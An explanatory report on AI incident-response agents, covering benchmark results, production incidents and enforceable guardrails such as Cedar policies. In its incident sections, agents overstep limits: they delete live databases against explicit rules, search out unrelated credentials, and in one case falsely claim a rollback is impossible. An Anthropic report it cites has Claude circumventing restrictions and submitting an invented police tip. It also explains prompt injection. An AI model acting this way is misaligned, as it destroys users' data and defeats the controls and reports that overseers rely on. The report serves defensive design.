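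The score covers three stages of the agent's response to each fault. Let *a* be 1 if the agent correctly groups at least one of the fault's alerts into an incident, and 0 otherwise. Likewise, *b* is 1 if the agent names the exact service and change or component responsible, and *c* is 1 if its repair restores the service while the fault is still active. A fourth variable, *d*, is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading secrets, at any point in the run.

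Score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × the average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

Multiplying the terms enforces the order, so a repair earns nothing unless the agent has also grouped the alerts and located the fault. Suppose an agent faces four faults. It handles one completely and earns 1, groups the alerts for another without locating it and earns 1/3, and misses the other two. Its average is 1/3, which gives a score of 33.3. One forbidden attempt, even a blocked one, would halve the score to 16.7.

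The formula can overrate an agent that never fixes anything. An agent that grouped and located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7. The researchers' own Orbit agent scored 25.6 purely by sorting alerts, with no correct diagnoses or repairs.

Keep-agent scored highest of the ten methods, at 41.3. It combines fixed rules for grouping alerts with one call to a language model in each turn. A runbook with no AI came second, at 33.5. It rolls back a release when errors or delays rise, adds copies of a service that has become unavailable, and restarts most other things. Claude Code and Codex, using the same cheap models as the other agents, scored between 8.1 and 20.4.

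The most successful method, the runbook, repaired 2.4% of the faults while they were active. In extra runs with different sequences of faults, one agent repaired 5.1%. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, and it did so three times.

Agents usually acted on the right service but chose the wrong remedy, or chose the right one too late. In one case, Claude Code identified a service with a faulty release, but tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules blocked before it found the correct rollback. The fault expired two minutes later, before the rollback had taken effect.

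Tian and colleagues also compared the harm to customers under each agent with the harm in a run where nobody intervened. Several agents appeared to increase the harm by up to 50%, and others to reduce it by up to 23%. But Orbit, which took no actions, appeared to reduce it by up to 7%, and another agent appeared to increase it by 24% after only five actions in three runs. Differences of that size are hard to attribute to the agents.

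The repair rate is also a poor predictor of how well a startup with a strong model would do. Tian and colleagues chose cheaper models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and kept spending under $8 a run. They designed the load to be heavier than a typical hour in production. A diagnosis that gives the right cause in unexpected words scores nothing. The same agent, a simple design called ReAct running on Kimi K2.5, did much better in lighter runs where faults stayed active until the end.

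| Faults in the run | Share repaired | Share handled through all three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

The runs differed in other ways, including how often the benchmark started the agent, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of load. But it suggests that the near-zero repair rate comes largely from having many faults at once and short deadlines. The ticket company will rarely have six faults at once, but this agent left half the faults unrepaired even when it had five and plenty of time.

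### Do small errors add up?

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, argues that even a very reliable agent becomes unreliable over a long run. He told AWS's annual conference that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops "equates to about a 35% success rate" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). He was launching AWS Greenlight, a product that checks agents' actions against fixed rules, so AWS has a commercial interest in the argument.

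The arithmetic is nearly right. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999^1000, or about 36.8%. That is the success rate only if a single error ruins the whole run and is never corrected.

Attempts in Incident-Arena averaged 68 steps, so a thousand steps would cover about 15 incidents. For the ticket company, Garman's figure for a thousand steps is therefore the chance of getting through about 15 incidents without an error, and many errors would do no harm. At his error rate, 93% of 68-step attempts would contain no error.

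If checks catch and reverse nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of completing a thousand steps without an uncorrected error rises to about 90%. SREGym offers some evidence that agents do recover from their mistakes. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one, and it repaired 62% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. But an agent won't correct a mistake it hasn't noticed, and in Incident-Arena agents declared partial repairs complete.

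Errors aren't independent either. An agent that misunderstands a system will probably make several related mistakes in a row. Suppose errors are just as common overall but come in groups of ten. A group would then start about once in 10,000 steps, so about 90% of thousand-step runs would again be clean. The remaining runs would each contain ten errors from a single misunderstanding. Repeating the work with a similar agent might not help. In the failing disk example, the agent attributed the problem to the application in every run.

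Garman's calculation is best read as a warning about long unsupervised runs. His error rate is too low for single incidents. If independent, uncorrected errors were the only cause of failure, GPT-6 Astra's 64.3% success rate over 68 steps would imply an error rate of about 0.65% per step, more than six times his figure.

### Evidence from real use

The gains Google has published from using AI on real incidents come from tools that help engineers rather than replace them. One tool shows the on-call engineer a likely cause and suggests how to check it. In an A/B test, the tool cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%.

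Another tool assembles the relevant evidence for each incident on one page and can start repairs from existing playbooks. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit it with a cut of roughly 44%, but only for "supported incidents", and they don't describe an A/B test for that figure. The tool relies on more than a hundred automated checks, which Google's product teams wrote for their own systems and a startup would not have. It probably works best on the kinds of failure those teams already knew about.

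AI Operator, Google's agent that can take action, has run on thousands of incidents. Google compares its actions with those of human experts and marks a repair as correct only if the details match, such as the exact program and version to roll back. The company's paper doesn't give a success rate, though this comparison should yield a meaningful one. The paper describes one case in which the agent diagnosed and fixed the problem and another in which it did neither.

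Zhao and colleagues, whose literature search ran to August 2026, grade evidence by how closely the test resembles real operation.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design or proposal | That the idea is feasible |
| E1 | A benchmark, including planted faults | How systems compare, but not how they handle natural failures |
| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed | Performance on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
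| E3 | Real deployment or a user study | That people use the system, but not that results improved |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | That results improved |

SREGym, Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon all provide E1 evidence, no matter how realistic their applications are. AI Operator's thousands of incidents would count as E3. Google's A/B test comes close to E4, but its published result covers only recovery time, and the tool it tested only gives advice.

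None of the 22 language-model systems in the survey's audit has E4 evidence. Twelve have reached E3, but mostly for advice or investigation. Two can alter a live service, Nissist and Stratus. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. Its main evidence is a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Stratus, the strongest at repair in SREGym, can undo its own changes, but its evidence comes only from benchmarks. The audit covers systems from published research, so it doesn't establish how well the commercial agents from AWS, Microsoft or NeuBird perform.

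The survey found one E4 result, for Narya, a system that predates language-model agents. Narya predicts failures that would interrupt virtual machines and chooses a preventive step from a short, fixed list. Its operators compared outcomes in production over fifteen months. Because Narya has so few possible actions, they could test each one and measure the harm it did. An agent that can choose almost any command is much harder to test this way.

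There is less evidence about agents with more power, because measuring an agent's mistakes in production requires letting it make them. Google has enough incidents for a controlled comparison, but a small company doesn't. At two incidents a month, the ticket company would have 24 after a year, too few to reliably tell an agent that repairs 65% of them from one that repairs 50%.

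## What has gone wrong when agents could change live systems?

Some companies have unintentionally let agents make mistakes in production. The four cases below involve general coding agents, not the dedicated operations agents that AWS, Microsoft and NeuBird sell, so they are most relevant to a startup that assembles its own AI-managed stack.

### Replit and the SaaStr database, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the investor behind SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, spent nine days building an app on Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs programs from a user's description. He wanted a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog.

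Replit used a single database for testing and live data, and the agent could write to it. SaaStr accepts some blame in its account of the incident, because no one there had considered that testing and live data would share a database.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the program, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as an instruction in the chat, because Replit had no way to enforce one. After some database queries returned nothing, the agent ran commands that deleted the live data. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked", which doesn't explain why empty results led to a deletion.

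The database had held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. As The Stack pointed out, Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that also reversed database changes, but the agent couldn't read it. Lemkin announced the same day that the rollback had worked, in a post that LatestLY reproduced.

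Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases and limited the agent to the development one by default. Replit (2025) announced on August 1 that the agent could read the documentation. The company also planned a mode in which users could discuss changes without risking any being made, though SaaStr notes that this wouldn't enforce a freeze.

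### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon has said what the issue was.

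Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", four people familiar with the matter said. It had the same permissions as the engineer who ran it. AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but this time it did not.

The result was a 13-hour interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in parts of mainland China. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. It hasn't described how it restored the service. Afterwards AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training.

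Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the newspaper's report, blaming a misconfigured role and arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon did not dispute the 13 hours or the deletion in the rebuttal. The company had already told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

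The two sides also disagreed about a second incident, which employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older AI coding tool. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But it had told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances", and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon therefore seems to accept that a second incident happened, but not that it affected AWS customers.

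### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system. The agent was Cursor, a widely marketed coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

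It needed a Railway credential to do that, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. The token is a string of characters that lets a program send commands to Railway.

News reports differ on whose token this was, but the two companies' accounts agree that it was PocketOS's. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the token to add and remove web domains. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the token gave access to the whole account. The agent therefore used a valid credential and did not need to break into Railway.

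Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because those limits control where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token restricted to staging would have protected the live data, but one restricted to production, for managing the live domains, could presumably still have deleted the production volume.

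The agent sent a single command that deleted the production database within nine seconds. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the deletion for 48 hours, but the agent used the API, which carried it out immediately. Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Models write such explanations after the event, so they are weak evidence of its cause, though this one is consistent with the command.

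The backups stored with the volume also appeared to be gone. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest clients had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

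More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, as both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) for *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, and the API deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane's post, which has had more than 6.8 million views, predates the recovery, so retellings based on it alone overstate the final loss.

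Railway now holds every API deletion for 48 hours, delays the deletion of backups, and is reviewing how it presents the different kinds of token. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, a Railway employee had already told another customer that API deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The customer had asked on Railway's support forum, in *Postgress volume lost*, whether a deleted volume could be recovered.

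### A live database mistaken for a disposable one, July 2026

The fourth case involved a personal website that compares software tools. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates it to July 28 and links to the developer's Reddit post. The fullest account is Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, on a Russian security news site.

The developer was using Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to rework the site's comparison pages. The developer connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

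The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure and records each change in a file called a migration. To compare the intended structure with the migrations, older versions of Prisma need a second, disposable database, called a shadow database. Prisma empties it at the start of every run and replays the migrations there. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database without asking for confirmation, then started rebuilding it from an outdated set of migrations.

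The command was `prisma migrate diff`. In most tools "diff" lists differences, so someone skimming the agent's command log could easily have missed the danger.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including almost 130 entries about tools, 21 comparisons, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated migrations had never included them. This happened about ten minutes into the session. The agent then stopped to check the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database, which was a far more accurate report than Lemkin got.

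The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. Antipov doesn't report any changes to the developer's setup afterwards, but the makers of Prisma responded within two days. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) used the case to promote Prisma 8, which has no shadow database and no command to reset a database.

The developer complained that weaker models had worked on the same project and never wiped anything. Crane made a similar point about PocketOS, which was paying for Anthropic's flagship model at the time. Two anecdotes can't show whether stronger models delete more or less than weaker ones, but they are a reason not to treat a better model as the only safeguard.

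### When a restriction looks like a fault

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases that help explain how an agent can end up doing something nobody wanted, although no customer lost a database in them. The report groups Claude's actions into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that was behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

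In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reported that one form was a tip to the police that Claude had invented. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

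An operations agent needs to be persistent to be useful, because repairing a service means getting past obstacles such as failed commands, timeouts and missing settings. But restrictions, like faults, often reach the agent as error messages. The PocketOS agent treated a credential that didn't work as a fault to fix, and looked for another that would work.

Some error messages include instructions for bypassing a restriction. Madden quotes two from database tools. One gives the `--force` option for running the command without interaction, and the other gives an option that ignores warnings about data loss. An agent trying to make the command succeed is likely to follow these instructions. In one case Madden cites, a developer asked for a change to a single field and the agent dropped 87 tables because the project's settings pointed at production.

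### Four shared causes

| Cause | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong environment | Tests and live data shared a database | Not reported | Agent assumed only staging was affected | Agent named the live database as disposable |
| Broad credentials | Agent could write to live data | Engineer's permissions, broader than expected | Token covered the whole account | Unrestricted access to the live database |
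| Backups within reach of the same credential | No, the rollback worked | Not reported | Partly: off-site copies survived | Not reported |
| No delay on deletion | Immediate | Not reported | Immediate through the API | Immediate, with no prompt |

**Broad credentials** are the only cause known to be present in all four cases. None of the agents needed the ability to destroy live data for the work its user wanted, except possibly Kiro, whose task isn't public.

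**Confusion between test and live systems** played a part in all three database losses. Abdelwahab argues that an agent often doesn't really understand an action's blast radius, meaning how much of a system the action can damage. Engineers know that a mistake in production does far more harm than one in staging, even when the API treats the two alike. An agent sees a volume as a string of letters and digits, which doesn't show that a business depends on it. The agent has to look that up, and in the PocketOS case it apparently didn't.

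**If the same credential can also delete the backups**, an outage can become a permanent loss. Madden mentions an agent that deleted a database on Amazon's cloud and its snapshots. PocketOS avoided permanent loss because its host, Railway, had copies that the token couldn't delete, but other customers can't count on that. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a small business asked Railway for the same help after a command wiped its live data from inside the database. A reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway protects separately.

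The lack of any delay mattered because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. If the deletion had been subject to the 48-hour delay that the dashboard already had, he could have cancelled it on Friday afternoon, before any driver turned up to collect a car.

Each cause made the others worse, so removing one could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller. A permission rule blocking the agent from production, for example, would have prevented all three database losses, regardless of the agent's reasoning. The ticket company could easily have all four causes: one cloud account, the founder's token on her laptop, backups in the same account and an API that deletes on request.

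### Would a person have done the same?

People have also lost data in these ways. Whenever older versions of Prisma found a database in a state they couldn't handle, they suggested a command that wipes it. According to Madden, people ran it and deleted their databases, and agents later did the same. Prisma's documentation also warned against using one address for both the live and the shadow database, a mistake anyone can make by pasting text into the wrong field.

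Amazon is right that access settings matter whether a person or an agent makes the change. If the engineer's role hadn't allowed the deletion, neither Kiro nor a careless colleague could have carried it out. Amazon's remedy, peer review, covers both people and agents.

But Amazon's argument shows only that an engineer could have deleted the environment, not whether one with the same permissions and the same problem would have. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but neither the newspaper's report nor Amazon's rebuttal includes figures to check this.

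Abdelwahab gives some reasons to expect agents to differ from people. An agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift, whereas a person who types a command knows why. An agent also tends to continue after a mistake and may make things worse, when a person who noticed it would usually stop and ask for help. This second contrast doesn't always hold, since Claude Opus 5 did stop and report the damage. Speed is a clearer difference, because the deletion took nine seconds and Crane had no chance to step in.

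All of these explanations come from parties with something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro, Abdelwahab works for the host, Madden was promoting a new product, and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he blamed Cursor and Railway. But their explanations are compatible. In the three database cases, an agent took a destructive step that nobody had asked for, and ordinary software carried it out. A startup can do little to stop an agent from attempting such a step, but it can change its own access settings.

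### What a count of incidents can't show

Cyera, which sells data-security products, has collected 188 cases of agents causing trouble. A collection like this can show that such failures affect more than a few users and more than one company's models. In *Critical Bug Report*, for instance, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes losing an entire database after the agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to reset an administrator's password.

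The count of 188 failures can't show how often agents fail, because it leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong. The failure rate would be about 1.9% if those failures came from 10,000 sessions with access to live systems, but about 0.002% if they came from ten million. A startup might reasonably accept the lower risk and refuse the higher one.

The number of failures is uncertain too. Companies rarely publicise their own mistakes, and the Kiro case became public because employees talked to a newspaper. Dramatic losses also attract more attention than routine successes, such as an agent fixing a mismatched credential. Some incidents may be counted twice. The AI Incident Database links three reports to the July 2026 case, and one of them dates it to early August, so someone compiling incidents from headlines could record it as two events.

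A simple total also counts a wiped hobby site the same as a Saturday on which car rental firms couldn't find their bookings. Cyera has a commercial reason to prefer a large number, though that doesn't make its cases false. Finally, a count of agent failures can't settle the argument between Amazon and its critics, because it doesn't compare agents with people who had the same permissions and did the same kind of work.

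## What limits can be enforced outside the AI model?

The Replit and PocketOS agents both broke rules that existed only as text in a prompt. A prompt changes what a model is likely to do but can't force it to comply. The model processes the instruction alongside every later error message and log line, and any of those can have more influence on what it does.

A limit has to apply at the point where the model's text becomes an action. The ordinary software that makes each tool call can check the request first and refuse it, regardless of the model's confidence. A deterministic guardrail is a fixed rule for this check that always gives the same result for the same request and the same facts about the system.

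AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises companies to treat the model as an untrusted actor. AWS criticises three other ways to control an agent. Fixed workflows remove uncertainty but leave the agent unable to handle unforeseen faults. Relying mainly on human approval slows the agent and leads to approval fatigue. Checks inside each tool are harder to evade than a prompt, but at a large company they are spread across many tools and hard to audit. AWS favours a single checkpoint outside both the agent and its tools, and sells a product that provides one. A five-person company with a dozen tools has less to audit but would still benefit from keeping its rules in one place.

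### Text that strangers can write

An operations agent reads a lot of text that strangers can influence. Support tickets come straight from customers, and if a ticket buyer types a sentence into the name field and the payment fails, that sentence may end up in the error log. Models don't reliably distinguish commands from data, so a sentence that looks like an instruction may change what the agent does next. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection, and a company should assume that any log, support ticket or tool result could contain an injected instruction.

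A gate checks the requested action and ignores the reasons for it, so it can block the action without detecting the injected instruction that misled the agent. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech, makes this point in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). An attacker could still steer the agent towards something the rules allow, such as rolling back to a version with a known security hole, so whoever writes the rules should consider what an attacker could do with each permission.

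### Whose credentials the agent uses

If an agent signs in as the founder, no gate can apply stricter rules to the agent than to her, and nobody can tell from the record which of them acted. Kiro had an engineer's permissions when it deleted the Cost Explorer environment. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say every agent needs an identity that machines can distinguish from a person's. With such identities, Google can reserve some actions for people and trace every other action to a particular agent.

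Google also grants agents access only when they need it, with no standing permissions. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. A token that expired after fifteen minutes would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry doesn't limit what a credential can do while it is valid, though, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A token that could only manage web domains could not have been used for the deletion, even if it never expired.

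Most of an agent's work is investigation, which doesn't require permission to change anything. The ticket company could give its agent one role for reading metrics, logs and the release history, and a second role for repairs, which the agent can use only through the gate. The reading role needs limits too, because settings files often contain passwords and tokens.

### Checks on each action

A default-deny gate refuses every action that no rule allows. Nirmata's *Policy Driven Authorization for AI Agents with Kyverno and AWS AgentCore* (2026) includes an example with the opposite default, which denies any operation whose name begins with "delete" if the target is production and allows everything else. That rule wouldn't have stopped `migrate diff`, the command that emptied a live database in July 2026. With default-deny, a company only has to list the commands it uses, rather than anticipate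 every dangerous one.

At Google, any system that agents use must support dry runs, which predict what an action would do and how much it would affect, without changing anything. A dry run of the PocketOS deletion could have shown that the volume held the production database. Dry runs help only if a rule or a person acts on the prediction and the dry run itself is harmless. A developer could easily have mistaken `migrate diff` for a harmless dry run.

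Rate limits cap how many actions an agent may take in a given period. A circuit breaker stops the agent automatically when something looks wrong, such as five failed repairs in a row. Google requires both, mainly to prevent runaway loops. They would help with an agent that keeps restarting the checkout program, but they don't protect against a single disastrous deletion, because any rate limit above zero allows at least one action.

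Agents often send several requests at once, which can defeat a badly written limit. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a company that caps transfers at $5,000 in total. An agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. If it adds up requests, it denies the third. A cap on new servers could fail in the same way.

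Capacity checks confirm that the rest of the system can cope with an action. Before Google's tools move traffic away from a group of machines, they verify that enough capacity remains elsewhere, whether an agent or a person made the request. Suppose the ticket company's agent has added a second checkout server during the Friday sale. Each server can handle 25 requests a second, and 40 are arriving. Restarting one server would make the queue grow by 15 requests every second, so the check would block the restart. On an ordinary afternoon, with 10 requests a second, the check would allow it.

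### How Google's gateway handles a request

Google combines these checks in Actus, the safety gateway between AI Operator and production. A request passes through it in five steps:

1. AI Operator picks a mitigation from a list that Actus supplies, such as diverting traffic or adding capacity.
2. Actus fills in the missing parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. It performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for conflicts with other actions in progress.
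4. If AI Operator has asked to act alone (L3) but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.
5. Once the action goes ahead, Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to find out whether it worked.

The risk assessment accounts for releases in progress, the remaining error budget, other incidents and the time of day. Diverting traffic from a group of machines might be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk when the region is busiest.

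At the ticket company, a similar gate might let the agent restart checkout without approval on a quiet Tuesday. On Friday at 18:05, during a sale and fifteen minutes after a release, the agent would have to call the founder first. If she didn't answer, it would wait, and customers would keep seeing errors. Downgrading reduces the risk of a bad action but increases the risk of a delay. A company with nobody on call would lose its agent's help in the incidents the gate classifies as most dangerous.

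The check for an open incident offers little protection if the agent can open incidents itself, so a startup that copies the design should let only its monitoring service open them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often Actus downgrades requests or how many harmful actions it has stopped, so the case for it rests on its design.

### A sample policy for five actions

The policy below would suit the ticket company if it ran at least two copies of each service. A schema is the structure of a database's tables.

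| Action | Allowed at once | Needs the founder's approval | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | An incident is open, the other copies can carry the traffic, and this is at most the third restart in an hour | Any other restart | |
| Roll back a release | It undoes only the latest release, which didn't change the schema | Any other rollback | |
| Scale up | The total stays at four servers or fewer | Five to ten servers | More than ten |
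| Change a database schema | On a test copy | In production, after a dry run and a tested backup | In production without both |
| Delete a database | | | Always |
| Anything else | | | Always |

This policy could have let the founder sleep through the Monday incident, when a memory fault slowed payments at two in the morning. The agent could have restarted the program, seen the memory fill again, and rolled back the latest release.

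It would have been less helpful on the Friday of the ticket sale. The simplest repair was to set the connection pool back to 50, but no rule covers that setting, so the gate would have blocked the change. The company could add a rule that lets the agent choose any pool size up to 50. The upper limit matters because agents in Incident-Arena often fixed a pool and then raised its size too far.

Deletion stays blocked even with approval. If the founder wants to delete a database, she can do so with her own login.

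### Writing the rules in Cedar

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting and managing agents, has a feature called Policy that checks agents' tool calls against a company's rules. Agents send their calls through a gateway, which checks each one and, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, logs every decision. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language AWS developed for specifying who may do what. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced Policy, and Netskope's *Governing Agentic AI at the Decision Point* dates its general release to March 2026.

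Two of the ticket company's rules might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ScaleUp",
  resource
) when { context.input.totalServers <= 4 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DeleteDatabase",
  resource
);
```

A request goes through if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference. The gateway already denies deletions unless a rule permits them, but the second rule will still block them if someone later adds a `permit` rule that is too broad.

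The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would always deny, so the ticket company's agent would never see `DeleteDatabase` in its list.

The values in `context.input` come from the agent's own tool call. This is safe for the number of servers, because an agent that asks for four gets four. It wouldn't be safe for a field such as `incidentOpen`, where the agent could fill in "true", or for one recording whether a database belongs to staging or production. PocketOS's agent guessed wrong about that, and a gate that relied on its answer would have been wrong too. Facts about the system have to come from a source the agent can't edit, such as the cloud provider's records. For the restart rule, the simplest solution is to have the restart tool check the incident and the spare capacity itself.

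### What a solver can prove about the rules

Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory of earlier requests, so its rules are simple enough to translate into mathematical formulas. A program called a solver can then check the rules against every possible request, including those nobody thought to test.

When someone edits the rules, the solver can check whether they have become looser by searching for a request that the new rules allow and the old rules don't. If it finds one, the company has an example of what the edit would let through. If it proves that no such request exists, the edit permits nothing new.

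AWS illustrates this with a shop that gives a discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone adds a condition, so that the exception applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. With *q* for the quantity and *L* for "includes a limited-edition product", the rules are:

Old: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*

New: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

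The extra condition narrows the exception, so the discount applies to more items, even though the rule looks stricter. Under the new rule, 73 limited-edition items that the old rule excluded get the discount.

The analysis also finds rules that always apply and rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. It can find a `forbid` rule that completely cancels a `permit` rule. If AgentCore detects such errors when a company attaches its rules to a gateway, it rejects the rules and reports the reason.

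AWS says it used Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs, to prove separately that the policy language itself is correct (Computer Weekly, *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*). That should reassure a customer that the gateway interprets the rules properly, but it doesn't show that a limit of four servers is sensible.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

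Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can't express rules such as "at most three restarts in an hour" or "only after the founder approves". In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. The gateway stores this history. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), agents never see the policy logic or access the stored history.

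AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if someone approved the sale of the same number of shares in the same company within the past hour. The ticket company could write its approval rule for schema changes this way. In AWS's example the approval is the result of an earlier tool call, so the ticket company's approval tool must get the founder's answer through a channel the agent can't use, such as an app on her phone. Otherwise the agent could approve its own request.

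The restart limit depends on the session ID, because Dogwood counts events only within a session. Whoever calls the gateway supplies that ID, and a new ID starts a new count. If the agent's own program chose the ID, an agent that crashed and started again would be allowed three more restarts. The company could instead have its monitoring service assign one ID to each incident. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* also introduces rate limits in the gateway itself.

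Dogwood rules also work only if the gateway and everything it controls are in the same AWS account and region. Many companies keep test and live systems in separate cloud accounts so that a mistake in one can't damage the other, and they would presumably need a gateway in each account.

A company that uses Dogwood's conditions about history also loses Cedar's main advantage, because its set of rules can no longer be formally analysed. InfoQ reports that AWS's analysis tools for Cedar can't handle such conditions. For the ticket company, these conditions would include the restart limit and the approval rule.

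### Greenlight and dangerous combinations

AWS Greenlight, launched in preview on December 1, 2026, is meant to extend proof to sequences of tool calls. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a company sets it up. The company selects material such as runbooks, security standards and records of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Automated reasoning then checks the rules for conflicts and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. Once the company approves the rules, Greenlight deploys them to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source program that isolates an agent from the rest of the system. Developers can use Greenlight from Kiro, Claude Code or Codex.

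Enforcing rules outside the agent isn't new, the analyst Frank Dickson of Dickson Research told CBINEWS. AgentCore Policy already does it, and so does an open-source toolkit that Microsoft released in April. AWS's Chinese press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, calls Amazon Greenlight the first of its kind. Dickson thinks the new part is its search through every order in which an agent could call its tools, including for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) also reports that it looks for such combinations.

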